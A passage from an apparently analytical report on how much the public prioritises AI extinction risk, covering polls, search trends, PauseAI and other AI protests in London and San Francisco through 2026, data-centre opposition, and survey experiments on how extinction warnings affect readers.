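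The politics of data centres may be the first sign of such a change. In Pew's October survey, 61% of voters disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and only 8% liked them. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked such officials. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them. The decision is local and voters can identify the official who supports it, so it can decide how they vote. However, people can oppose a data centre because of noise, water or electricity prices without any view on whether AI could end humanity.

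### Did the events of September change the ranking?

The figures of 1% and 2% all predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and the warnings from other Anthropic researchers made headlines. Later polls suggest that AI was still well behind other issues when Americans voted on 3 November. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report of 29 October, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities. Two days later, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) listed the same top three, with immigration and crime among other leading concerns. On the eve of the election, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI.

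None of this rules out a rise, since AI's share could have tripled that autumn, to 6%, and still been nowhere near the top. That would matter a great deal to a movement, because roughly ten million more people would put AI first. The Iran war is a reason not to put too much weight on the type of ranking, though. It got 2% in Navigator's pick-one question in May and came third in October, when people rated each issue's importance. Some of that difference must be due to the question, but some must be due to the war dragging on.

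### The same gap in 2023 and 2025

AI's low priority is neither new nor confined to the United States. In April 2023, shortly after the pause letter, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults online and weighted the answers to match the population. YouGov's question about being "concerned" had left unclear how much people actually worried about AI, so Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society.

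When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried day to day about negative effects of AI of any kind, an estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and fewer than 10% a lot or more. Daily worry about extinction alone was presumably rarer, although 46% told YouGov that same month that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

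The survey didn't ask how much people worried about anything else, an important gap that Elsey and Moss acknowledge. Most people may also worry little about nuclear war day to day. The survey's most useful result may be that daily worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find harms such as job losses easier to imagine, or feel more able to do something about them. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that a question about overall harm captures every kind of concern at once.

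The best evidence from outside the United States comes from a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity, so the low rank did not reflect enthusiasm for the technology. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

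The paper's two descriptions of the ranking are not quite consistent. In one place people ranked AI "alongside other issues", which implies they were given a list, and in another they did so "unprompted". Offering a list can change the percentages a lot, as the Pew experiment shows, though AI has scored low in America either way.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures, along with economic and social change, that make life less stable. If so, asking about AI separately understates its political importance, and a campaign could reach people through the problems they already rank highly. AI might worsen two of the problems that ranked above it, unemployment and mental health. But people can rank unemployment highly without blaming AI for it, so the ranking alone doesn't show that they would give a campaign about AI and jobs the same priority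 they give to jobs.

### What people searched for

Unlike surveys, search data show what people look up without being asked. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which charts how often people search for a phrase, to see whether the big warnings had made the public curious. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the one-sentence extinction statement and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with news about suicides linked to chatbots, including the death of a teenager named Adam Raine.

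This is the paper's most suggestive evidence that a near-term harm can get people interested in policy. A parent who reads about Raine and then looks up AI regulation has connected the story to a possible remedy without a campaigner's help.

The Google Trends data is also weak evidence. Google Trends doesn't give the number of searches. It sets the highest point on a chart at 100 and scales everything else to it, so a phrase can look flat because it shares a chart with a much more popular one. The results also depend on the phrase chosen. Someone alarmed by the extinction statement might type "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us", and few people outside the field would think of "AI extinction". The tool doesn't show who is searching, either. Many students go back to school in late August, and some of the searches for AI regulation may have been for schoolwork.

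Even a perfect count of searches would measure curiosity, which is closer to awareness than to salience. Many people search for celebrity news without wanting politicians to act on it. Someone who has followed AI for years and would vote on it has little need to search for "AI extinction".

The search data also end in August 2025, before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the Statement on Superintelligence came out, and a year before the break-ins and resignations of 2026. They show that the warnings of 2023 led few people to search Google for that one phrase. A fairer comparison would track several everyday phrases for each danger through September 2026.

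## Who has protested about AI, in what numbers and over what?

Protests about AI have grown from two people outside a London office in 2023 to about 1,000 marching through the city on 21 November 2026. That march, the largest so far, was called by a group that openly warns of extinction, and it demanded a pause on the most advanced AI. Two weeks later, a march about AI's present harms drew fewer people along the same route. These crowds are still tiny beside those of established movements. Trippenbach and colleagues were right in November 2025 that the warnings had produced no sustained mobilisation, and a year later this is still roughly true of the United States, though no longer quite true of London.

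### The record before the 2025 paper

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants companies to stop developing frontier models until somebody knows how to make them safe. Its British director, Joseph Miller, says that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the group's first UK protest, outside Google DeepMind (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*).

By that October the group, only a few months old, was more ambitious. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* listed protests at seven locations in six countries, including San Francisco, Boston, The Hague and Melbourne. Another protest followed on 1 November at the Bletchley Park summit, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023) ran a few billboards in London beforehand. The number of locations is a poor guide to turnout, because a handful of volunteers is enough to put a city on the list. By the spring of 2025 the British branch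 had still never drawn 50 people to a protest, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account of its growth.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind in London. Because one person can hold a hunger strike alone, these protests show that a few people felt strongly but give little indication of how many agreed with them.

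There had been almost no other protests when Trippenbach and colleagues published. Their historical claim was correct, and if anything generous, since there had been hardly any mobilisation to sustain.

### London in 2026

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google around King's Cross station. About 300 people took part at the march's peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, while one of the organising groups counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. The marchers demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would back one in principle.

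PauseAI's main partner in the protest was Pull the Plug, founded a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug campaigns on harms that AI already causes and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop it. PauseAI estimated that each group brought about half the crowd.

The marchers' reasons were just as mixed. Transformer found that many brought up data centres and water. A picture-book maker had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but did not want to "promote the extinction of humanity". The extinction warnings had mobilised perhaps half of the 300 marchers.

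In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, PauseAI UK held an emergency protest outside Downing Street. Foot dates the protest to 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to 16 September. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks" and that huge numbers were joining for the first time.

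Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, but doesn't say who counted them or what signing up involved. If it only meant filling in an online form, it took about as long as signing the Statement on Superintelligence. At least one volunteer has done much more. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who believes that AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She has put her degree on hold to work against it, and helped organise the emergency protest. The extinction message clearly can move people to act, even when it means large personal sacrifices, but it's unclear how many people are as committed as Rehman.

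The rally of 21 November gives the best indication so far. About 1,000 people, most of them young, walked from near the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to demand an international treaty halting the training of the most advanced models, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*. One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The attendance figure is uncertain because CiudadCCS, a city newspaper in Caracas, doesn't attribute it to the police or anyone else. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number for what PauseAI called its largest rally to date, but both reports may be repeating the organisers' figure.

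Even so, the rally beat PauseAI's own forecasts. After February the group had aimed for a protest at least twice as large, so about 600 people. It had also calculated that attendance was doubling every seven months, which would have meant about 700 people by late November. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives that doubling time only "very roughly", and when questioned in the comments, the group conceded that nobody should take the figure seriously. But if half of February's crowd belonged to Pull the Plug, the number who came for PauseAI's cause rose more than sixfold in nine months.

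A trend based on such small numbers is weak evidence about the future. In the scenario PauseAI hopes for, a million people march in Westminster and force the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, or nearly six years at the old rate. The scenario also relies on an AI catastrophe frightening the public before then.

On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their own "March Against The Machines" from the BBC to Downing Street, with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front. Mills puts the turnout in the hundreds. The protesters demanded state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complains about misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. It does not mention extinction, although one placard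 at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

### The United States in 2026

American protests have been more widely spread but smaller. Stop the AI Race, the campaign behind the San Francisco march of 11 July, protested again that September. On the 17th, nine days after Coxon's warning, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). The next day, protesters marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic. One hostile blogger called them a "small but vocal contingent".

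About 24 people came to the rally, even though extinction was all over the news that week and the rally was in the city where the companies are based. This counts against the idea that a frightening enough warning will bring people out. A Saturday march might have drawn more people than a Thursday morning rally, but the same publicity had led PauseAI UK to talk about huge numbers of new recruits.

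The broadest protest of the year was the national walkout of 20 October, organised by the non-profit Irreplaceable. Activists rallied in about 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules first. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had launched Irreplaceable in August to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal legislation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

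Reports from individual sites suggest modest crowds. About two dozen protesters stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students walked out in New York state. The Boston crowd may have been larger. Two days before the protest, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other institutions outside the Massachusetts State House.

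The whole walkout drew about 1,200 people if San Francisco was typical, or 5,000 if the average site had 100. No Kings, a network of progressive groups opposed to Donald Trump, planned about 2,600 events for a single day in October 2025 and said that 5 million people had attended its previous day of protest (Michigan Public, 2025). It drew millions again in March 2026, according to NPR's *No Kings protests across the country* (2026). The comparison is harsh, since No Kings has a president to oppose and half the electorate to recruit from. But it shows that Americans were still willing to march in the year when so few of them marched about AI.

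San Francisco's next protest drew more than 100 people to Anthropic's headquarters in November, when the company's shares began trading, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable versions of themselves, and a stronger role for government. Four times as many people came as had joined the walkout at OpenAI's office, even though such a technical demand seems unlikely to appeal to a passer-by.

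### A coalition with a long list of complaints

Irreplaceable campaigned on both extinction and near-term harms. The sign-up page for its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* opens with quotations from Hubinger, Coxon, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI "might kill everyone", followed by two US senators. Below the quotations, Irreplaceable accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities. Its slogan mentions both kinds of harm, with the group refusing to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

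The page uses extinction differently from the one-sentence statement of 2023, which company heads signed. It accuses some of the same people, using their own words as evidence, and treats anger at them as the right response. Extinction is the worst of its accusations, and a nurse or an illustrator may already believe the others.

Irreplaceable at first listed 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United, Women's March, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, and Stop the AI Race. It later had 22. Some are large organisations whose members know how to run a protest, while PauseAI has had to build such a membership from nothing. However, an organisation's support doesn't guarantee that its members will attend, and the crowd outside OpenAI was no bigger than the one Stop the AI Race had gathered in September.

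The people who came talked mostly about more immediate concerns than extinction. Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". At Purchase College, north of New York City, a student finishing a degree that included computer science worried about entry-level jobs, and another complained that people could no longer write a basic essay. Reporters speak to only a few people at each event, so extinction may have mattered to others in the crowd.

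### Which message drew more people?

The table classifies the main protests by what the organisers demanded and how they argued for it, because nobody surveyed the marchers. "Extinction" here includes loss of control over AI.

| Date | Protest | Turnout | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest, London | 2 | Extinction |
| September 2025 | Hunger strikes, San Francisco and London | 3 | Extinction |
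| 28 February 2026 | March through King's Cross, London | About 300 at its peak | Both |
| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race at Dreamforce, San Francisco | About two dozen | Extinction, judging by the organiser |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable's walkout, about 50 US sites | About two dozen at OpenAI's office | Both |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's stock market debut, San Francisco | More than 100 | Extinction |
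| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK's rally, London | About 1,000 | Extinction |
| 5 December 2026 | March Against The Machines, London | Hundreds | Near-term harms |

The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison of the messages. Both marches took place on a Saturday in the same city, two weeks apart, and followed the same route. If warnings of extinction deter people from protesting and present harms motivate them, the December march should have been larger. It also had the backing of Extinction Rebellion, which has years of experience organising street protests.

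This was only one comparison, and many things besides the message could have affected the result. PauseAI had just gained its new recruits, and some people may have skipped the second march because one in a fortnight was enough for them. The work put into organising each march also matters. *One year of PauseAI UK* attributes the group's drop in attendance in February 2025 to its organiser being busy, and says that turnout always tracks the hours spent organising. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a movement built around catastrophic risk is bound to be smaller.

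PauseAI agrees with part of the 2025 paper. It accepts that many people will care more about losing their job, or about autonomous weapons, than about extinction, and calls such worries a good stepping stone. Unlike Trippenbach and colleagues, it keeps the catastrophic risks at the centre. It argues that this makes it the obvious place to go for anyone newly alarmed about future AI, and that its name stops it from watering down the demand. What happened in September fits that argument well. When the warnings came, frightened people could search for "pause AI" and find an organisation that had been asking for that for three years.

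### Opposition to data centres

The most widespread resistance to AI is local. In a Gallup poll published in May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed. In YouGov's poll that spring, 18% were very concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but data centres arouse much more of the strong feeling that gets people to attend meetings.

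Local opponents of data centers also win some disputes. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, estimated in 2025 that they had helped to block or delay $64 billion worth of American projects. Most of that value was in projects that were only delayed and may still go ahead. No protest over extinction risk is known to have delayed the training of a frontier model.

The difference makes sense given how a neighbour can oppose a data centre. Suppose a developer wants to build one on farmland that she drives past at the edge of a small county. The planning board will vote on the second Tuesday in March, after a public hearing. Its five members live in the county, some are elected, and three of them can stop the project. If she brings two dozen people, they will fill the room and the board members will remember it. Outside OpenAI's office, the same group would get a picture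 on a local news site.

PauseAI's supporters have none of this. The danger they warn about isn't tied to a place, and experts disagree about whether it will arrive in two years or ever. The prime minister can refuse to negotiate a treaty but can't secure one alone, because other governments would also have to sign it. A company head asked to pause if all the others do can agree in principle, as Hassabis has, and then carry on while waiting for them. Anthropic's stock market debut gave protesters a place and a date, which may partly explain the larger turnout, but no official was there to vote on recursive self-improvement.

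Campaigners have noticed this advantage. Global Action Plan, which coordinated demonstrations against data centres around Britain on the last weekend of February, also supported the London march, and the words "our backyards" in Irreplaceable's slogan are meant to appeal to the same local opponents. Those opponents may not join a wider campaign about AI. Somebody who objects to the noise, or to the effect on her electricity bill, gets everything she wanted when the developer moves to the next county, even though AI development continues. Data-centre campaigns are good evidence that concrete, local demands mobilise people, but it's much less certain that those people will also campaign for the laws that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

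### Are the protests manufactured?

Some critics don't believe that the protests reflect public feeling at all. Eastman (2026), writing on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, puts "protests" in quotation marks when describing events in San Francisco, at an OpenAI office near Seattle and in Poland. Eastman presumably mentions T-shirts and robots in the article's title, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, to suggest that someone paid to stage the events.

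Miller has responded to a related suspicion, that the warnings are a marketing stunt by AI companies. He called the suspicion "totally understandable", but said that many of the world's top scientists agree about the risk and that he wished it were a hoax. His response does not address who is behind the crowds.

PauseAI UK's small budget is better evidence against the claim that panic about AI is being manufactured. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year, a sum the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on media content in a little over a month. In early 2026, PauseAI UK had no funding secured beyond the end of June. Its money came from PauseAI's international organisation, which has had significant funding of its own, so the British branch did not depend on small donations.

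The charge is stronger against Irreplaceable, where experienced organisers set up a national campaign and held a walkout in 50 places within three months. Still, any protest needs people to organise it. Paid organisers can announce a walkout, but students decide for themselves whether to leave class, and the modest attendance suggests that nobody was paying people to take part.

### Does the claim still hold?

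The movement remains very small. The largest rally drew about 1% of the 100,000 people MIRI considers necessary for a march to be worth holding. If 5,000 people joined the walkout, all the protesters in the table would together fill only a small part of a football stadium.

Organisers have a much better record of repeating protests. London had protests in February, September, November and December of 2026, and attendance clearly grew between the two for which there are PauseAI figures. San Francisco had at least five between July and November, with no steady rise in attendance. A year of repeated events in several cities is more than a burst of alarm after one shocking story. But most of the growth has come since September, and nobody yet knows whether it will last through a quieter year.

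Membership is harder to judge. In early 2026 PauseAI UK could count on about 100 people to come when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. If even one in twenty of the tens of thousands who signed up in September became active, the organisation would be transformed, and November's attendance is consistent with roughly that rate. A better measure of lasting support will be how many are still involved in September 2027.

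Politicians have begun to respond, mostly to lobbying rather than large protests. More than 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter of August 2025, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The group then helped to arrange a parliamentary debate that December, and one MP, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed. A few capable people achieved this through memos and meetings before any large protest took place. PauseAI UK's film screening in Parliament attracted two MPs and one member of the House of Lords.

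The deputy prime minister, Louise Haigh, said in September that the government needed to "heed the warnings", meaning those from people at the forefront of developing AI. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Irreplaceable quotes Sanders's announcement of 3 September, which came days before Coxon resigned and almost seven weeks before the walkout. The walkout therefore can't have caused the bill, but the bill does give protesters something specific to demand of other members of Congress.

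The claim of November 2025 therefore needs to be narrower. Warnings of extinction have now helped to build a small, persistent protest movement in London, but not one large enough to make politicians anywhere afraid of losing votes. Little in the record supports Trippenbach and colleagues' other suggestion, that organising around catastrophic risk might be counterproductive. PauseAI recruited best in the month that was most frightening for the public, and groups that care about present harms were willing to march beside it. However, September's warnings coincided with news of AI agents breaking into companies, so Miller's recruits may have joined as much because of the hackings as because of Hubinger's 10%.

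The year's protests give mixed support to the paper's advice to begin with harms that people can already see. The advice fits the fights over data centres very well. It does less to explain why the walkout drew only two dozen people to OpenAI's front door, even though 22 organisations backed it and it covered jobs, water, privacy and extinction.

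## What does an existential-risk message do to the people who read it?

People who have just read that AI could end humanity rate that danger higher than people who haven't, and they stay about as worried as before about lost jobs, bias and misinformation. The increase is usually small. Researchers have mostly measured it within minutes of the message, so nobody knows how much remains a month later. A large British trial in March 2026 compared how willing different dangers made people to act, and extinction came last.

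### How a survey experiment works

Suppose the bus driver in Ohio reads an article about extinction and then tells a pollster that she is very concerned. The article may have frightened her, or she may have read it because she was already frightened. A survey experiment rules out the second explanation because participants don't choose whether to read the article. A researcher might recruit 2,000 people, have a computer randomly assign half to read the article and half to a control group that reads nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions. With 1,000 people in each group, the anxious, the young and the liberal are spread about evenly between the two. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance can explain, the article caused the difference.

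A before-and-after study has no control group. Researchers ask the same people the same question before and after the message, and people who can tell what result the researchers hope for may change their answers to match.

Even good survey experiments exaggerate what a real campaign would achieve, because they pay people to look at an article they might have scrolled past. But since 2023, most control groups have included people who had already heard the warning from Hinton or in the news. The experiments therefore measure the effect of one more message, which is probably smaller than the effect the idea had when it was new.

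### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest set of experiments. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part more than once.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with its opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about damage AI does now, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't be mistaken for differences in content.

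Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Survives correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
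| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
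| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just misses |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column refers to the correction Hoes and Gilardi made for the number of hypotheses they tested. They registered 69 before collecting their data, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three or four would look true by luck alone.

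The extinction headlines moved readers slightly in the direction their senders would want. The shift was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6% of its range. In the same month, the headlines moved readers about 3% of the range of the ten-point scale, and that result is not statistically significant after the correction.

The capability question was also imprecise. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, and after the February experiment Hoes and Gilardi realised that this wording might mix up likelihood and impact. Polls that ask whether AI "could" threaten human survival have the same weakness.

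Present harms stayed well ahead of catastrophic risks throughout. In June, even after reading five headlines about the end of the world, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because extinction would be far worse than harms such as job loss. People may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad, or a few lines of text may not have been enough to make them picture what extinction would involve.

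### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article written in reply, describes a Washington Post piece published a week later that called the danger "purely hypothetical". These critics questioned the evidence for the danger and also worried about its effect on present problems. Newspapers have limited space and legislators limited time, so a frightening story about a future machine may draw attention away from people a biased hiring system is rejecting now. Critics added that this would suit AI companies, which could look responsible by worrying about superintelligence while resisting rules on the products they already sell.

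If readers' minds work that way, extinction headlines should make present harms seem less serious. Only one result in the table clearly fits that prediction, the fall of 0.42 in May, which is larger than June's rise in fear of catastrophe on the same kind of scale. But the June experiment, which recruited 4,800 people to May's 3,000, found a slight rise in how serious present harms seemed. The people who rated present harms as less serious in May also rated them as more likely, which is hard to explain as distraction. In February, the extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of doing harm today.

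Bad news about one aspect of AI probably either makes people a bit more suspicious of other aspects or has no effect. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or".

These experiments answer the objection for ordinary readers but not for governments, where the trade-off may be real because a minister has to choose which AI bill to introduce first. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. In a year full of talk about extinction, President Biden's October executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. But at the Bletchley Park summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with extreme risks. The British organisers said other international processes were already handling the rest.

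Because extinction warnings did not distract readers from other harms, campaigners have one less reason to choose between the two messages. Irreplaceable put extinction and stolen work on the same web page, and these results give no reason to think that the extinction quotations made readers care less about the theft.

### Fear, hope and the belief that rules work

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi, who varied the danger, an Oxford master's student varied only the tone. The student, Johanna, posted her dissertation results on the Effective Altruism Forum under her first name. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none, or about 300 people per group if the groups were equal in size.

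All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they got out of control. One article discussed only the dangers, a hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who gave the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Yet readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one.

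Fear also had the largest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Johanna's question about the pause included a short overview of different opinions on it, so the effect held after at least a brief reminder that some people disagree. Older people and women were more likely to support a pause.

Johanna asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles, including the frightening one, were more in favour than the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be chance, so the result does not establish that hope raised support more than fear did.

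Johanna attributes the hopeful article's narrow lead to its readers believing more strongly that regulation would work and finding the article more credible. Feeling hopeful did not itself seem to explain the result, and people who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation. This suggests that a message could work by both frightening readers and convincing them that a rule would help. The mixed article attempted something similar, but it didn't come first on any of Johanna's main measures.

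The experiment also came closer to measuring mobilisation than most. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were more inclined than the control group to look for further information in the next six months and to start a conversation about the risks. The increases were small, but they count against the idea that a frightening article makes people want to drop the subject, at least right after reading it.

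Johanna acknowledges that this was her first study of this kind, that she had one summer to do it, and that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so a commenter on her post wondered whether some other difference between the texts had produced the results. She randomised which article people read but couldn't randomise how afraid they felt, and people who are easily frightened by an article may have favoured a pause anyway.

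### Single sentences, whole articles and named victims

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much people read. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment embedded in a national survey before most people had thought about the subject. Some people read a sentence about AI as social progress, and others read a "Pandora's box" sentence in which AI could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one, and 58% among people who read neither. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

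Longer texts have larger effects. In an American experiment of May 2024, people read a 400-word mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, healthcare, safety and education, or a matching article about its benefits. On seven-point scales, the negative article cut support for developing AI by 0.67 and increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by only 0.24. The experiment wasn't about extinction, but one result is relevant to any warning about AI. The negative article reduced support for the technology about three times as much as it increased the importance people gave to regulating it. Both effects are probably overstated, because the researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article but didn't screen the control group in the same way.

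Stories about a single victim seem to raise more concern than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one short story about a danger from AI. The dangers included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Ward's team wrote two versions of each story, one about a person who suffered and one that gave the scale of the problem in figures. Every story raised concern, but the ones about a person raised it significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

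The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was invented and set in the future, while the other stories came from news reports. A danger evidently doesn't have to have happened yet to move people, provided the writer can show it harming a recognisable person. This matters for extinction messages, because nobody has died of superintelligence and the victims would be everyone. But nerve gas is much easier to picture than a machine with the wrong goals, so the finding may not carry over to loss of control.

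*Effective AI Outreach* describes a smaller pilot in which short explanations of AI risk increased concern and support for regulation among 100 participants. Its author considers public outreach the most urgent cause in AI safety. With so few participants, the result is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment.

### The first media tests and an evening at Harvard

The earliest tests used real media items. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023) summarised a study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks. The summary appeared on 9 March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter. Georgiadis surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a compilation of Elon Musk's warnings or a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's. She asked them what might cause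 human extinction and how likely it was.

Awareness rose but, according to Otto's summary, support for military involvement in AI development did not, which answers one worry about side effects. In a follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, participants also rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a wider range of media items.

Neither study is strong evidence by itself. Somebody who watches Musk predict disaster and is then asked to list possible causes of extinction can easily write "AI" without having changed their mind. The studies are useful mainly because their first participants had not yet lived through the warnings of 2023, so they were closer to a fresh audience than anyone researchers could recruit today.

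Three years later, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave in anonymous surveys before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

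The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but people were choosing between broad bands, and this was a move of only one band, from 40–60% to the next one up. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. If this pattern holds generally, a campaign gains most by reaching people who have barely heard the argument, and there are fewer of them every year.

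The audience was already more concerned about AI than the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. There was no control group, Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and some people may have given higher numbers to be polite. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure.

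### From a questionnaire to a petition

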